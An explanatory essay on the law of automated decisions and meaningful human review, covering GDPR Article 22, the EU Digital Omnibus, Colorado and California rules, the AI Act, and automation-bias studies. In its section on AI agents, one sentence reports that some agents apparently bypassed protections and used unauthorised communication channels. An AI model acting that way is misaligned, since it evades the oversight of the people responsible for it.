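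British courts may take account of SCHUFA but do not have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK had left the EU. A British candidate could still argue that the score was the real decision. She would probably do better to argue that the recruiter's involvement was not meaningful, since the statute now makes meaningful involvement the explicit test.

### The EU's plan to loosen Article 22

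In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Commission wanted the article to list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, rather than state a right not to be subject to them. It also wanted to clarify what "necessary" means in the exception for contracts.

On a strict reading, an automated decision is not necessary if a human could make it. The exception would then cover almost nothing, because people made decisions about loans and jobs long before software did. The Commission proposed that an organisation could rely on the exception even if a human could also have decided. Under a recital in the proposal, an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive. The proposal would make it much easier for lenders and employers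 to automate decisions openly.

Member state governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, at first resisted. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported in March that the Council's first compromise text appeared to have removed the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi welcomed this in *The Digital Omnibus* and described Article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

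The change returned a month later in a milder form. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, explains that the second compromise text kept the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, the prohibition and the wording of the three exceptions. The Commission's point about contracts remained in a recital. A recital guides courts but cannot override an article, so judges would have somewhat more room to insist that automation be truly necessary. In practice, though, most organisations would probably read the recital as permission to automate.

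The draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still contained the recital. Governments were due to approve their position at the end of June. According to *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Czech industry association AAVIT, the Council took the item off its agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time.

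The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported the next day that talks with the European Parliament would begin once MEPs had agreed their own. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), dated 10 November, still describes the changes as only a negotiating position. In December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording, as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

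If the recital becomes law, the EU will move some way towards the British approach while formally keeping its prohibition. The graduate employer could say that it needs automated rejection to handle 1,000 applications, even though its recruiters could read them. It would then have to offer the 900 rejected candidates a chance to have a human reconsider, which would take about four hours of work by the earlier estimate. Being open about the automation would then take much less work than the present law may require, but still more than the minute a recruiter needs to approve the list unread.

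## Laws that cover AI advice as well

Legislators can avoid the question of whether a human or a machine made a decision by attaching duties to every decision that a system's output affects. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, takes this approach. California's new privacy regulations stay closer to the older model and cover a tool only if it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Organisations must comply with both from 1 January 2027.

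### Colorado's test

The Colorado Act replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. It concerns software that processes personal data and generates an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. Much office software fits that description, so the Act's main limit is that the output must also "materially influence" a "consequential decision". An output does so if it is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and "affects the outcome", for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. "Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" do not count.

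This test still applies when a person signs off on the decision. According to *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, the Act has no general exception for tools whose output a person reviews. The firm expects most AI hiring tools to meet the test, because an employer would have little reason to use a tool whose output made no difference to its decisions.

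The Act applies to decisions about education, jobs, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It has no minimum size for deployers. However, it covers little in some of these areas. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law does not think the Act applies to state and local governments, so it would not help a claimant whose benefits a state agency cuts on a system's advice. Hospitals and other bodies under federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the Act except as employers. Insurers that already follow Colorado's separate law on algorithms are treated as complying with the Act in their insurance business.

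A deployer must tell people in advance that it uses such a tool, though one prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language, and to explain the person's rights. That person may then correct wrong data, but not the score itself, and ask for "meaningful human review" of the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Act does not prohibit automated decisions, so an employer that meets these duties may reject people automatically.

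Colorado's detailed rules under the Act are not yet final. The Department of Law adopted them on 19 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), dated 27 November, the Attorney General must still give a formal opinion, the secretary of state must receive the rules and the opinion, and the rules become final 20 days after publication. The rules would have to be published by 12 December to be final when the Act takes effect. The Act applies to decisions from 1 January even if the rules are not final by then, although a federal court order currently restricts its enforcement.

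### California's test

Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two regimes for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In California, a business "substantially replaces" human decision-making if it uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. The regulations set three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A recruiter who signs a list without reading it fails the second condition, however senior she is.

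The regulations apply only to businesses that California's main privacy law covers. That law covers businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. The regulations cover decisions in areas including finance, housing, education, employment and health care, but not insurance or public benefits. California also covers only decisions to provide or deny a service, while Colorado covers some decisions that offer people markedly worse prices or terms.

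California requires more before the decision. A business must explain, by the time it collects the information it will feed into the tool, what kinds of information affect the output, what part a human plays and how the business would decide if the person opted out. People can later ask how the tool processed their information and how the business used the result. The business must also let them opt out or, failing that, appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

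Zweifel-Keegan explains that an employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool only to assess whether candidates can do the job and the tool does not unlawfully discriminate. The scores in the graduate scheme might well qualify for this exception. A rejected Californian could then receive a detailed notice and an explanation but have no right under these regulations to ask a person to reconsider.

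### The three recruiters under each law

Suppose both laws apply to the graduate employer and it runs the same scheme in each state. The table shows how many of the rejections each law would probably cover, assuming the recruiters have the knowledge and authority California requires.

| What the recruiter does | People rejected | Covered in Colorado | Covered in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all 1,000 files and always agrees with the system | 900 | 900 | 0 |
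| Approves the list unread | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Reads only the top 100 and rejects 40 of them | 940 | 900, perhaps 940 | 900 |

The two laws differ mainly in how they treat the careful recruiter. California's regulations don't cover any of the 900 rejections because of the work she did. In Colorado, the result depends on whether the scores affected her decisions and on who has to prove it.

The Colorado Department of Law's August *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed to presume that an output influenced a decision when it concerned the person being decided on, the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding (or it screened what she saw), and the result matched it. All 900 of the careful recruiter's rejections meet these conditions. The Department asked for comments on two ways an employer could rebut the presumption.

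Under the first version, an output is de minimis only if its effect is trivial. The employer could show, for instance, that the recruiter recorded her own judgement before she saw the score. Under the second version, an output is de minimis unless it is a "substantial factor". The employer could show that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial other information, understood the subject and had the authority to decide. The careful recruiter would probably meet this test. The second version would therefore bring Colorado close to California's test and restore the line between human and machine decisions that the Act seemed to abandon.

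The adopted rules still appear broad. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an AI output may materially influence a decision if the person deciding reviews it or if it filters or narrows the information she considers. The firm's example is a manager who looks at an AI ranking of several hundred applicants and mainly interviews those at the top.

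The presumption proposed in August would not apply to the 40 candidates whom the selective recruiter rejected from the top 100, because the system had recommended them and the recruiter went against its advice. Their rejections may be the only ones in that round that a person really decided.

### How to measure influence

The presumption helps applicants because the employer holds the records. The EU's "draws strongly" test leaves unclear who must supply the evidence, whereas the Colorado Department of Law proposed that a deployer should have to disprove influence once the AI's output and the outcome match. This is a sensible way to assign the burden of proof, but a match is poor evidence of influence, which is the difference between what the recruiter decided and what she would have decided without the output.

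A mismatch between the advice and the decision is not good evidence that the person decided independently, either. Suppose a landlord would have asked for a $1,500 deposit without advice. A system recommends $2,500, the landlord thinks that is harsh, and he settles on $2,200. He didn't follow the recommendation, but it still raised the tenant's deposit by $700.

An employer could measure the influence of the advice by hiding it at random. Suppose the system recommends rejecting 500 applicants. The recruiter sees this advice for a random 250 of them and rejects 225, or 90%. For the other 250, she sees only the application and rejects 150, or 60%. Because the split was random, the two groups should otherwise be similar, so the advice raised the rejection rate by about 30 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 23 to 37 points.

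The recruiter would have rejected most of the people in the first group anyway, but an auditor who saw only that group would find 90% agreement and might conclude that the system had decided nine cases in ten. The same 90% is consistent with very different amounts of influence. The net effect would be zero if she had also rejected 90% of the second group, and 70 percentage points if she had rejected 20%.

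The 30 points are a lower bound on the share of decisions that the advice changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Some applicants may get through only because of the advice to reject them, for example if it makes the recruiter look harder at a file and she finds something good. Call the share she rejects either way *a*, the share she rejects only with the advice *b*, and the share she rejects only without it *c*. Then:

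- *a* + *b* = 90%
- *a* + *c* = 60%
- so *b* − *c* = 30%, and the share of decisions changed is *b* + *c* = 30% + 2*c*

If nobody got through because of the advice, *c* is zero and the advice changed 30% of decisions. The most *c* can be is 10%, because she let through only 10% of the applicants whose advice she saw. Ignoring sampling error, the advice therefore changed between 30% and 50% of decisions.

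Between a third and 44% of the people rejected with the advice on screen would have got through without it. But the experiment cannot show whether a particular applicant is one of them, and Colorado's test applies to individual decisions. A regulator would therefore have to treat strong average influence as grounds for covering every decision in the batch.

The method has practical problems too. A recruiter who has worked with the scores for years may have come to favor the kinds of applicants who score highly, so hiding the advice removes only part of its influence. If the employer has a fixed number of interview places, each extra person she lets through from one group leaves one fewer place for the other, which distorts the comparison. She also has to read the 250 files without advice, which takes about 21 hours at five minutes each, a modest amount of work for an occasional audit.

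An easier method is to have the recruiter record a provisional decision in each case, then show her the advice and see whether she changes her mind. This probably understates how much advice influences recruiters who see it before deciding, because people who have already recorded a decision may be reluctant to change it. That reluctance could be an advantage if recruiters always worked this way.

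Neither method shows whether the influence was good. The recruiter may have been too lenient, and the system may have corrected her. Colorado's notices and reviews apply whether the influence was good or bad. This is reasonable because nobody knows in advance which applicants the system has misjudged.

### Spreadsheets, notices and the old loophole

Businesses and consumer groups both objected to Colorado's draft rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the Department on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to narrow its presumption of influence to what the Act requires. He wanted the duties to start at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, and complained that the Department had not estimated what compliance would cost. The privacy group EPIC, with the Consumer Federation of America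 and Fairplay, urged the Department to strengthen the rules.

A test based on influence could cover every spreadsheet. To avoid this, the Colorado General Assembly exempted calculators, databases, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning. It also exempted some tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. These exemptions keep the law manageable, but they depend on the kind of software rather than its influence, even though a spreadsheet that adds up weighted marks can determine who gets a job as much as an AI model can.

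Summaries are harder to regulate. An AI summary that leaves out a candidate's best project could get her rejected without scoring her. The August proposal would have counted any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, so the law might have covered a tool whose summary called her unfocused, but probably not one whose summary only omitted the project.

Notices could also become so common that people ignore them. If nearly every employer posts the same sentence about automated tools, an applicant cannot tell which employers read applications. The disclosure after a rejection is more promising, because it reaches someone who has a reason to read it. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required a deployer to give specific reasons, and a reference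 to its internal standards was not enough. The deployer also had to describe the roles of the tool and any human reviewers.

Even so, an employer could comply without revealing much about the human's part in the decision. One sample disclosure in the draft is for a software developer whom a system did not recommend for promotion. It states that two people reviewed the decision and lists her evaluation and test scores as the reasons. She would not learn whether the reviewers had looked at her work or only at the recommendation.

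California's narrower test produces fewer notices and gives employers a reason to have someone read the files. It also brings back part of the old loophole. A signature alone no longer exempts a business from sending a notice, but the business still judges for itself whether its reviewers meet the three conditions that do. The British regulator's recruitment study suggests that employers often get this kind of judgement wrong, and an applicant who receives no notice has little reason to suspect a mistake.

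Colorado's employers have fewer chances to make that mistake, since the law probably covers any score a recruiter sees. But careful employers owe nearly the same duties as careless ones. That seems acceptable while the duties are mostly notices and reviews on request. It would be harder to justify if the same test triggered a ban, because lenders and employers would have to give up useful AI advice even when their staff considered every case.

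### How much review is commercially reasonable

In Colorado, the reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider "relevant, available primary evidence", and must not "default to the system output". But the deployer has to provide this review only to the extent commercially reasonable. The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law listed seven factors for judging what is reasonable, including the harm to the person, whether it could be undone, the deployer's size and the cost of the review. The adopted rules have similar factors, and according to the National Law Review, a deployer that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence.

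The draft also presumed that review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. A graduate who can apply for other jobs would probably not benefit from that presumption. Her claim might still be strong if few other candidates asked for a review, since an employer could hardly call a few hours of reviews unreasonable. If all 900 rejected candidates asked, the employer would have a better argument for refusing. Each candidate's right could become weaker as more people used it.

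Timing may matter as much as cost. An employer could send its disclosure 30 days after the rejection, and the draft gave it another 45 days to complete a review once someone requested one. By then, the employer might have filled the positions. The draft would have suspended the outcome during the review only "where possible".

Some reviews could also be very superficial. In one of the draft's examples, a shop's system refuses a customer a store credit card and she asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that her credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. This is in tension with the Act's requirement to consider primary evidence. An employer following the example could confirm that it had calculated a graduate's score correctly without reading her application. To get a fuller review under the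 draft, she would have to explain what the score had missed, such as an unusual career or a qualification the system did not recognise. The draft would at least have let her see her score and the information used to calculate it.

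## What the law asks of the human reviewer

Any rule that requires a human decision must define what the human has to do, and the second premise of the argument for regulation is that legislators can write that definition. Green surveyed oversight policies in 2022 and found none that precisely defined "meaningful" involvement. Regulators have since become more specific about most of its elements: authority, competence, information, time and actual consideration of the case.

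### The regulators' criteria

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of draft guidance on automated decision-making, lists five criteria for human reviewers. Three match those in the ICO's recruitment report: timely involvement, real influence over the outcome and authority to alter it. The reviewer should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. The criteria apply to every decision about a person.

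Three of the five criteria concern authority, which an employer can grant on paper without changing much in practice. A recruiter may have written permission to move a candidate above the line, but her manager may question her whenever she does. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. The new draft's five criteria do not repeat that point.

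The draft's competence standard requires knowledge of the system, but a recruiter also needs to know the job. If she understands how the software ranks engineers but cannot tell a good engineering project from a poor one, she has little basis for disagreeing with its rankings.

The criterion on information has a similar gap. It directs the reviewer to the data behind the decision, but a system may have misjudged a candidate because that data left something out. European guidance requires a broader review of automated decisions. An older ICO post quotes its requirement for a "thorough assessment", which includes any information added by the person affected.

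The hardest part to specify is what counts as considering a case. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. But the manager could confirm that the system had counted the late arrivals correctly without learning that the employee was late because a bus route had closed. The example does not show whether the manager has to ask why the employee was late.

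The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human was involved. In 2019 it said monitoring reports should identify reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had assessed its output, because their decisions might count as solely automated. In the graduate scheme, the careful recruiter who agrees with all 1,000 recommendations would therefore need to record her reasons, to distinguish herself from the colleague who approves the list without reading it.

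The draft does not appear to be final yet. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May and in July still listed the update among guidance in development. According to the ICO's landing page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous version will stay available until the new one is ready, and the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. In November, a law firm writing on Legal 500 still described that code as forthcoming. The five criteria are therefore the regulator's provisional reading of the statute, and a court could read the statute differently.

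### Seventy-two seconds per application

The ICO's criteria do not mention time. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation and the law firm Shoosmiths, says human review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". But a review can be timely, in that it happens before the decision takes effect, and still be far too short.

Suppose the graduate employer gives its recruiter 20 working hours to review all 1,000 applications. She has 72 seconds for each, including the time to open the file, look at the score and record a decision. Spending five minutes on each would take just over 83 hours, about four times what she has. Her authority and training make little difference if she doesn't have time to read the applications.

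She could divide the time unevenly. Spending 30 seconds on every file would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, leaving 11 hours and 40 minutes, enough to give 155 files another four and a half minutes each. This might be sensible, but a lot depends on how she chooses the 155. If she picks the candidates closest to the cutoff, a strong candidate whom the system ranked 800th gets only 30 seconds.

A legal minimum time per case would probably not help much. Seventy-two seconds may be plenty to check whether an applicant holds a required licence, and a recruiter under pressure could leave a file open while doing something else. A regulator could instead ask the employer how long it expected a review to take and how many hours it paid for. An employer that budgeted 20 hours, or 72 seconds per case, would have to explain what a recruiter could do in that time. This test shows only whether a real review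 was possible, but an employer can apply it before rejecting anyone.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

In a group of rulings on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether human reviewers had done enough. Drivers had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola for information about decisions that affected their work. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. It argued that these decisions were not solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, because members of a risk team in Kraków had investigated the cases and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

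The appeal court concluded that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers was little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its staff had and nobody had heard the drivers in person beforehand. The drivers were therefore entitled to an explanation of how Uber had reached the decisions.

Uber said that its staff had made the decisions, but the court treated formal authority as insufficient and looked for evidence that the staff were competent and had considered the decisions. Uber lost because it could not show that they had done more than approve deactivations without reading anything, though the court did not find that this was all they had done. This suggests that the ICO's advice to keep records is worth following. The ruling gives less guidance to a company that can show some training and some reading, because the court did not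 have to say how much would be enough.

In the Ola case, the court applied Article 22 to a score for how likely a driver was to commit fraud and to an earnings profile that Ola used to allocate rides. Ola had to explain both, so drivers could challenge assessments that the company's systems had produced about them well before any dispute over a particular ride.

### What providers must build and deployers must arrange

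The EU's AI Act regulates the reviewer's tools as well as her employer. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that filter job applications or assess candidates. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table shows how each might work in the graduate scheme.

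| What the reviewer must be able to do | What the provider could build | What still depends on the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong | Accuracy figures for different groups, and alerts for unusual results | Training, and time to follow up the alerts |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Warnings, or a screen that shows the application before the score | Workload, and how managers react to overrides |
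| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 62 means | Staff who know what the job requires |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A control that moves a candidate above the line | Permission to use it |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | A stop button that holds all the emails | Someone on duty who may press it |

A reviewer can misread a score even when the software works correctly. A score of 62 might mean that 62% of similar applicants did well in the job, or that this applicant scored higher than 62% of the others. A recruiter who confuses the two could reject a candidate whom the system rated quite highly.

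Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. The article does not mention giving reviewers enough time, although "support" could reasonably include it. Deployers are otherwise free to organise their own staff.

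Neither article generally requires a human to look at each case. An employer could perhaps comply by having a well-trained recruiter monitor thousands of automatic rejections and step in when something looked wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) therefore argues that complying with the AI Act's rules on automation bias and the assignment of reviewers does not stop a decision from counting as automated under the GDPR.

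The AI Act is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This shows that legislators can require a specific action when they want to, although confirming a match is easier to define than assessing a job application.

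Providers may also lack the information that reviewers need. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examine recruitment tools built on another company's general-purpose AI model. The firm that sells the recruitment tool must show that it complies with the AI Act, but may not be able to get the technical details it needs from the model's developer. The employer then has trouble overseeing the tool because the supplier only partly understands it.

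The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment. Until then, an applicant in the EU who doubts that anyone read her file has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### Awareness of automation bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name one. They welcome the law's attention to how people behave but doubt the duty will work as written.

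One objection is that the law requires the provider to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, although the bias arises in the deployer's office. Its causes include tiredness, workload, the difficulty of the task and whether reviewers have to answer for the results. The provider controls little besides the design of the screen and the instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers have a duty to deal with the causes they control. Their reading is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

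Enforcement is difficult because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider who issues a warning that has no effect has not complied, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Someone then has to show that the warning failed. One mistaken approval proves little, because a careful recruiter also makes mistakes. Re-running the process as an experiment would usually cost too much. The most practical evidence may be an expert's opinion on the working conditions, based on documents and on time stamps that show how quickly reviewers decided.

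The expert would also need to know which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which ten men and ten women apply for a job and a system selects four of the men and three of the women for interview. The provider's own standard treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the other's. Here it is 75%, so the result is unfair by that standard. Yet selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a reviewer who read the applications might reasonably conclude that the selection was fair. If she approves the selection, nobody can easily tell whether she used her judgement or deferred to the system.

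Awareness of automation bias may not reduce it. A recruiter with 72 seconds per file may know that she tends to trust the score and still have no time to do anything else. Laux and Ruschemeier note that measures such as a lighter workload can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, but Article 14 does not explicitly require them. A provider that wants to be safe could also create the opposite problem by attaching so many caveats to its system's output that reviewers reject good recommendations, which would harm the deployer and the people affected.

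They propose that the technical standards being written for the AI Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and cover other biases as well. That would let the standards improve as the evidence does. But a limit on how many cases each reviewer handles would be easier to enforce than a duty to be aware, because an inspector can count cases.

### California's rule on dismissals

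California's Senate Bill 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", gives the reviewer a more concrete task in decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers only those decisions, so it would not help the graduates.

According to the National Law Review, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for such a decision. An employer that "primarily relies" on one must have a human corroborate the output, using the data behind it or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the human cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

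This instruction is clearer than telling someone to consider a case. The reviewer has to compare the output with evidence, and the employee benefits if the evidence is missing. In the graduate scheme, by contrast, a recruiter who is unsure about a low score can leave it in place.

However, the statute appears to let the reviewer choose which evidence to check, and this weakens the rule. Suppose a call centre's software gives an employee a low productivity score because it failed to log a third of her calls. A manager who checks the score against the same log will find that it matches. He would discover the error only if he looked at something else, such as her sales records, or asked her.

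It also leaves "primarily relies" undefined. Suppose an employer bases a dismissal on a formula that gives the AI productivity score a weight of 45%, a supervisor's rating 30% and attendance 25%. The employee could argue that the employer primarily relied on the score because it was the largest factor, and the employer could argue that it did not because the score made up less than half of the total. Under a third reading, the answer would depend on whether the employee would have kept her job without the score, so it could differ for two employees assessed by the same formula. Courts will probably have to choose between these readings, and until they do, a cautious employer would corroborate all such results.

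After relying primarily on a system to make a decision, the employer must tell the employee so in a separate written notice. The notice must state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and name a contact who can answer questions. If she asks, the employer must describe the data about her that the system used. She can then at least see whether the missing calls counted against her. The law exempts workplaces whose union agreement clearly waives these requirements and meets certain other conditions, including protection against algorithmic discrimination.

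### Approving the work of an AI agent

All these rules are easiest to apply when a system produces one score and a human responds to it. An AI agent works in many steps and chooses some of them itself. Suppose the graduate employer gives an agent the 1,000 applications. For each candidate, the agent takes 200 steps to open documents, extract qualifications, look up unfamiliar universities, decide how to treat gaps in employment, write a summary and assign a rank. The recruiter then reads the summaries and approves a shortlist of 100.

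The recruiter may review only the last judgement in the chain and never see a much earlier one that mattered more. Suppose that at step 40 the agent treated two years spent caring for a parent as unexplained unemployment, and the summary says only "limited recent experience". She may consider that summary carefully and reasonably reject the candidate without learning the reason for the gap.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* classifies a reviewer's role by how often the process asks her a question whose answer can change the result. If she can only accept the agent's shortlist or stop the process, she is "trivially monitoring" it. If the agent offers three shortlists and she picks one, she acts only at the end. If the agent asks her about the employment gap before continuing, and consults her again on other points, she is involved in the process itself. The paper favors this last arrangement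 for its reliability, but accepts that it makes the outcome harder to predict and responsibility harder to assign. A single signature at the end at least makes it easy to tell who approved the result.

On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents, which ran until 20 November. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects organisations to assess the whole workflow when judging whether a decision is automated. Human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful. The ICO suggests involving people at "critical moments" and keeping logs that let an organisation reconstruct what happened.

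Reading the full logs would rarely be practical. At ten seconds per step, 200 steps take about 33 minutes, so the logs for 1,000 candidates would take 556 hours, more than six times as long as reading the applications. If only four of the 200 steps involve a judgement about the candidate and each takes 30 seconds to check, the total falls to about 33 hours. But somebody has to identify those four steps in advance, and agents may take intermediate steps that no user asked for.

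A simpler solution for the graduate scheme is for the recruiter to read the original application and reach her own view. How the agent reached its conclusion then matters less, but this takes the same 83 hours as before.

That solution is not available when the agent has gathered the evidence itself. Suppose a welfare office uses an agent to investigate a claimant for fraud, and the agent searches records, compares addresses and compiles a file. An official who reads the whole file sees only what the agent chose to look for and keep. To learn what the agent omitted, he would need its log or would have to repeat part of the investigation. Even the log may be incomplete. The ICO has made enquiries with AI developers after reports that some agents bypassed protections and used unauthorised communication channels. If the official stops the claimant's payments based on the file alone, he has reviewed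 the agent's conclusion without reviewing its investigation, and on the ICO's approach the office may still have made an automated decision.

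## Whether reviewers really decide

The third premise of the argument for regulation is that people who have a duty to decide will carry it out. But a recruiter whose employer gives her authority, training and time may still follow the system when it is wrong, or overrule it when it is right. The law addresses the second failure less. The AI Act, for instance, requires providers to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias but does not name the opposite tendency, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

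Fixing one failure can make the other worse. If a warning makes the recruiter more suspicious of every score, she will probably catch more errors but also reject more good recommendations. A study that counts only how often people follow wrong advice therefore cannot show whether their review improves decisions.

### Forty errors fixed and 45 introduced

Suppose a system makes recommendations on 1,000 applications and 900 are right, meaning that an expert panel with plenty of time would agree with them. A recruiter reviews all 1,000, correcting 40% of the 100 errors and overturning 5% of the 900 correct recommendations. She fixes 40 errors but adds 45, so 895 decisions are right, five fewer than if nobody had reviewed them.

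This recruiter is neither lazy nor incompetent. She is eight times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one, but there are nine times as many correct ones for her to spoil. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *f* the share of errors she fixes and *s* the share of correct recommendations she spoils, her review helps only if:

*f* / *s* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

Small changes in her performance, or in the system's, can reverse the result.

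| Situation | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Right before review | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 40 | 45 | 900 | 895 |
| She spoils 4% of correct outputs instead of 5% | 40 | 36 | 900 | 904 |
| She fixes 50% of errors instead of 40% | 50 | 45 | 900 | 905 |
| The system is less accurate | 80 | 40 | 800 | 840 |
| The system is more accurate | 16 | 48 | 960 | 928 |
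| She reviews only 200 uncertain cases, which contain 60 of the 100 errors | 24 | 7 | 900 | 917 |

An employer that buys a better system can thus turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one, even though her skills have not changed. It can also make her useful again by sending her only the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong. This depends on the system estimating its uncertainty accurately, and it leaves 40 errors in the cases that nobody reviews.

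A simpler test for yes-or-no decisions is whether more than half of her overrides are right. In the original case, 40 of her 85 overrides were right, or 47%, so she fails. An employer that only counts overrides would probably still think she was doing well.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If the errors she fixes are on average at least 12.5% more serious than the ones she introduces, her review does no net harm. This could easily be true if she mostly rescues strong candidates and her mistakes mostly give weak candidates an interview.

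### Following bad advice

Some of the clearest evidence of automation bias comes from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each in a standard category of suspicion. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

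The most experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of the mammograms when the machine's suggestion was correct, but for only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. All the groups also rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions, so the same radiologists made both kinds of error. However, the categories are finely graded, and radiologists often disagree about them even without a machine.

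Recruitment is less precise than radiology, and the latest evidence there is no more reassuring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for interview in 1,526 simulated hiring rounds. In each round, a participant saw a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to pick three candidates. The researchers compared white men with Black, Asian or Hispanic men who had closely matched work histories, and signalled race through names and membership of student or cultural groups. Each participant did some rounds with no advice or neutral recommendations, and others in which a simulated AI system favoured one group.

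Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the system favoured a group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. They did so whether the recommendations matched or contradicted common racial stereotypes, so the advice seems to have mattered much more than any prejudice the participants already had. The recommendations influenced even some participants who thought they were poor or unimportant.

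The experiment was a hard test because participants had four minutes for five CVs, or at most 48 seconds each, while the hurried graduate recruiter had 72. It also probably overstated the problem. When two candidates are equally good, following the system doesn't mean choosing a worse one, so a participant might sensibly use its recommendation to break the tie. She might have resisted if it had ranked an obviously better candidate last.

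Still, a biased system can do much of its damage in close cases, where each choice looks reasonable by itself and the discrimination appears only when someone looks at many of them together. A recruiter who reviews one candidate at a time could consider every file carefully and never see it.

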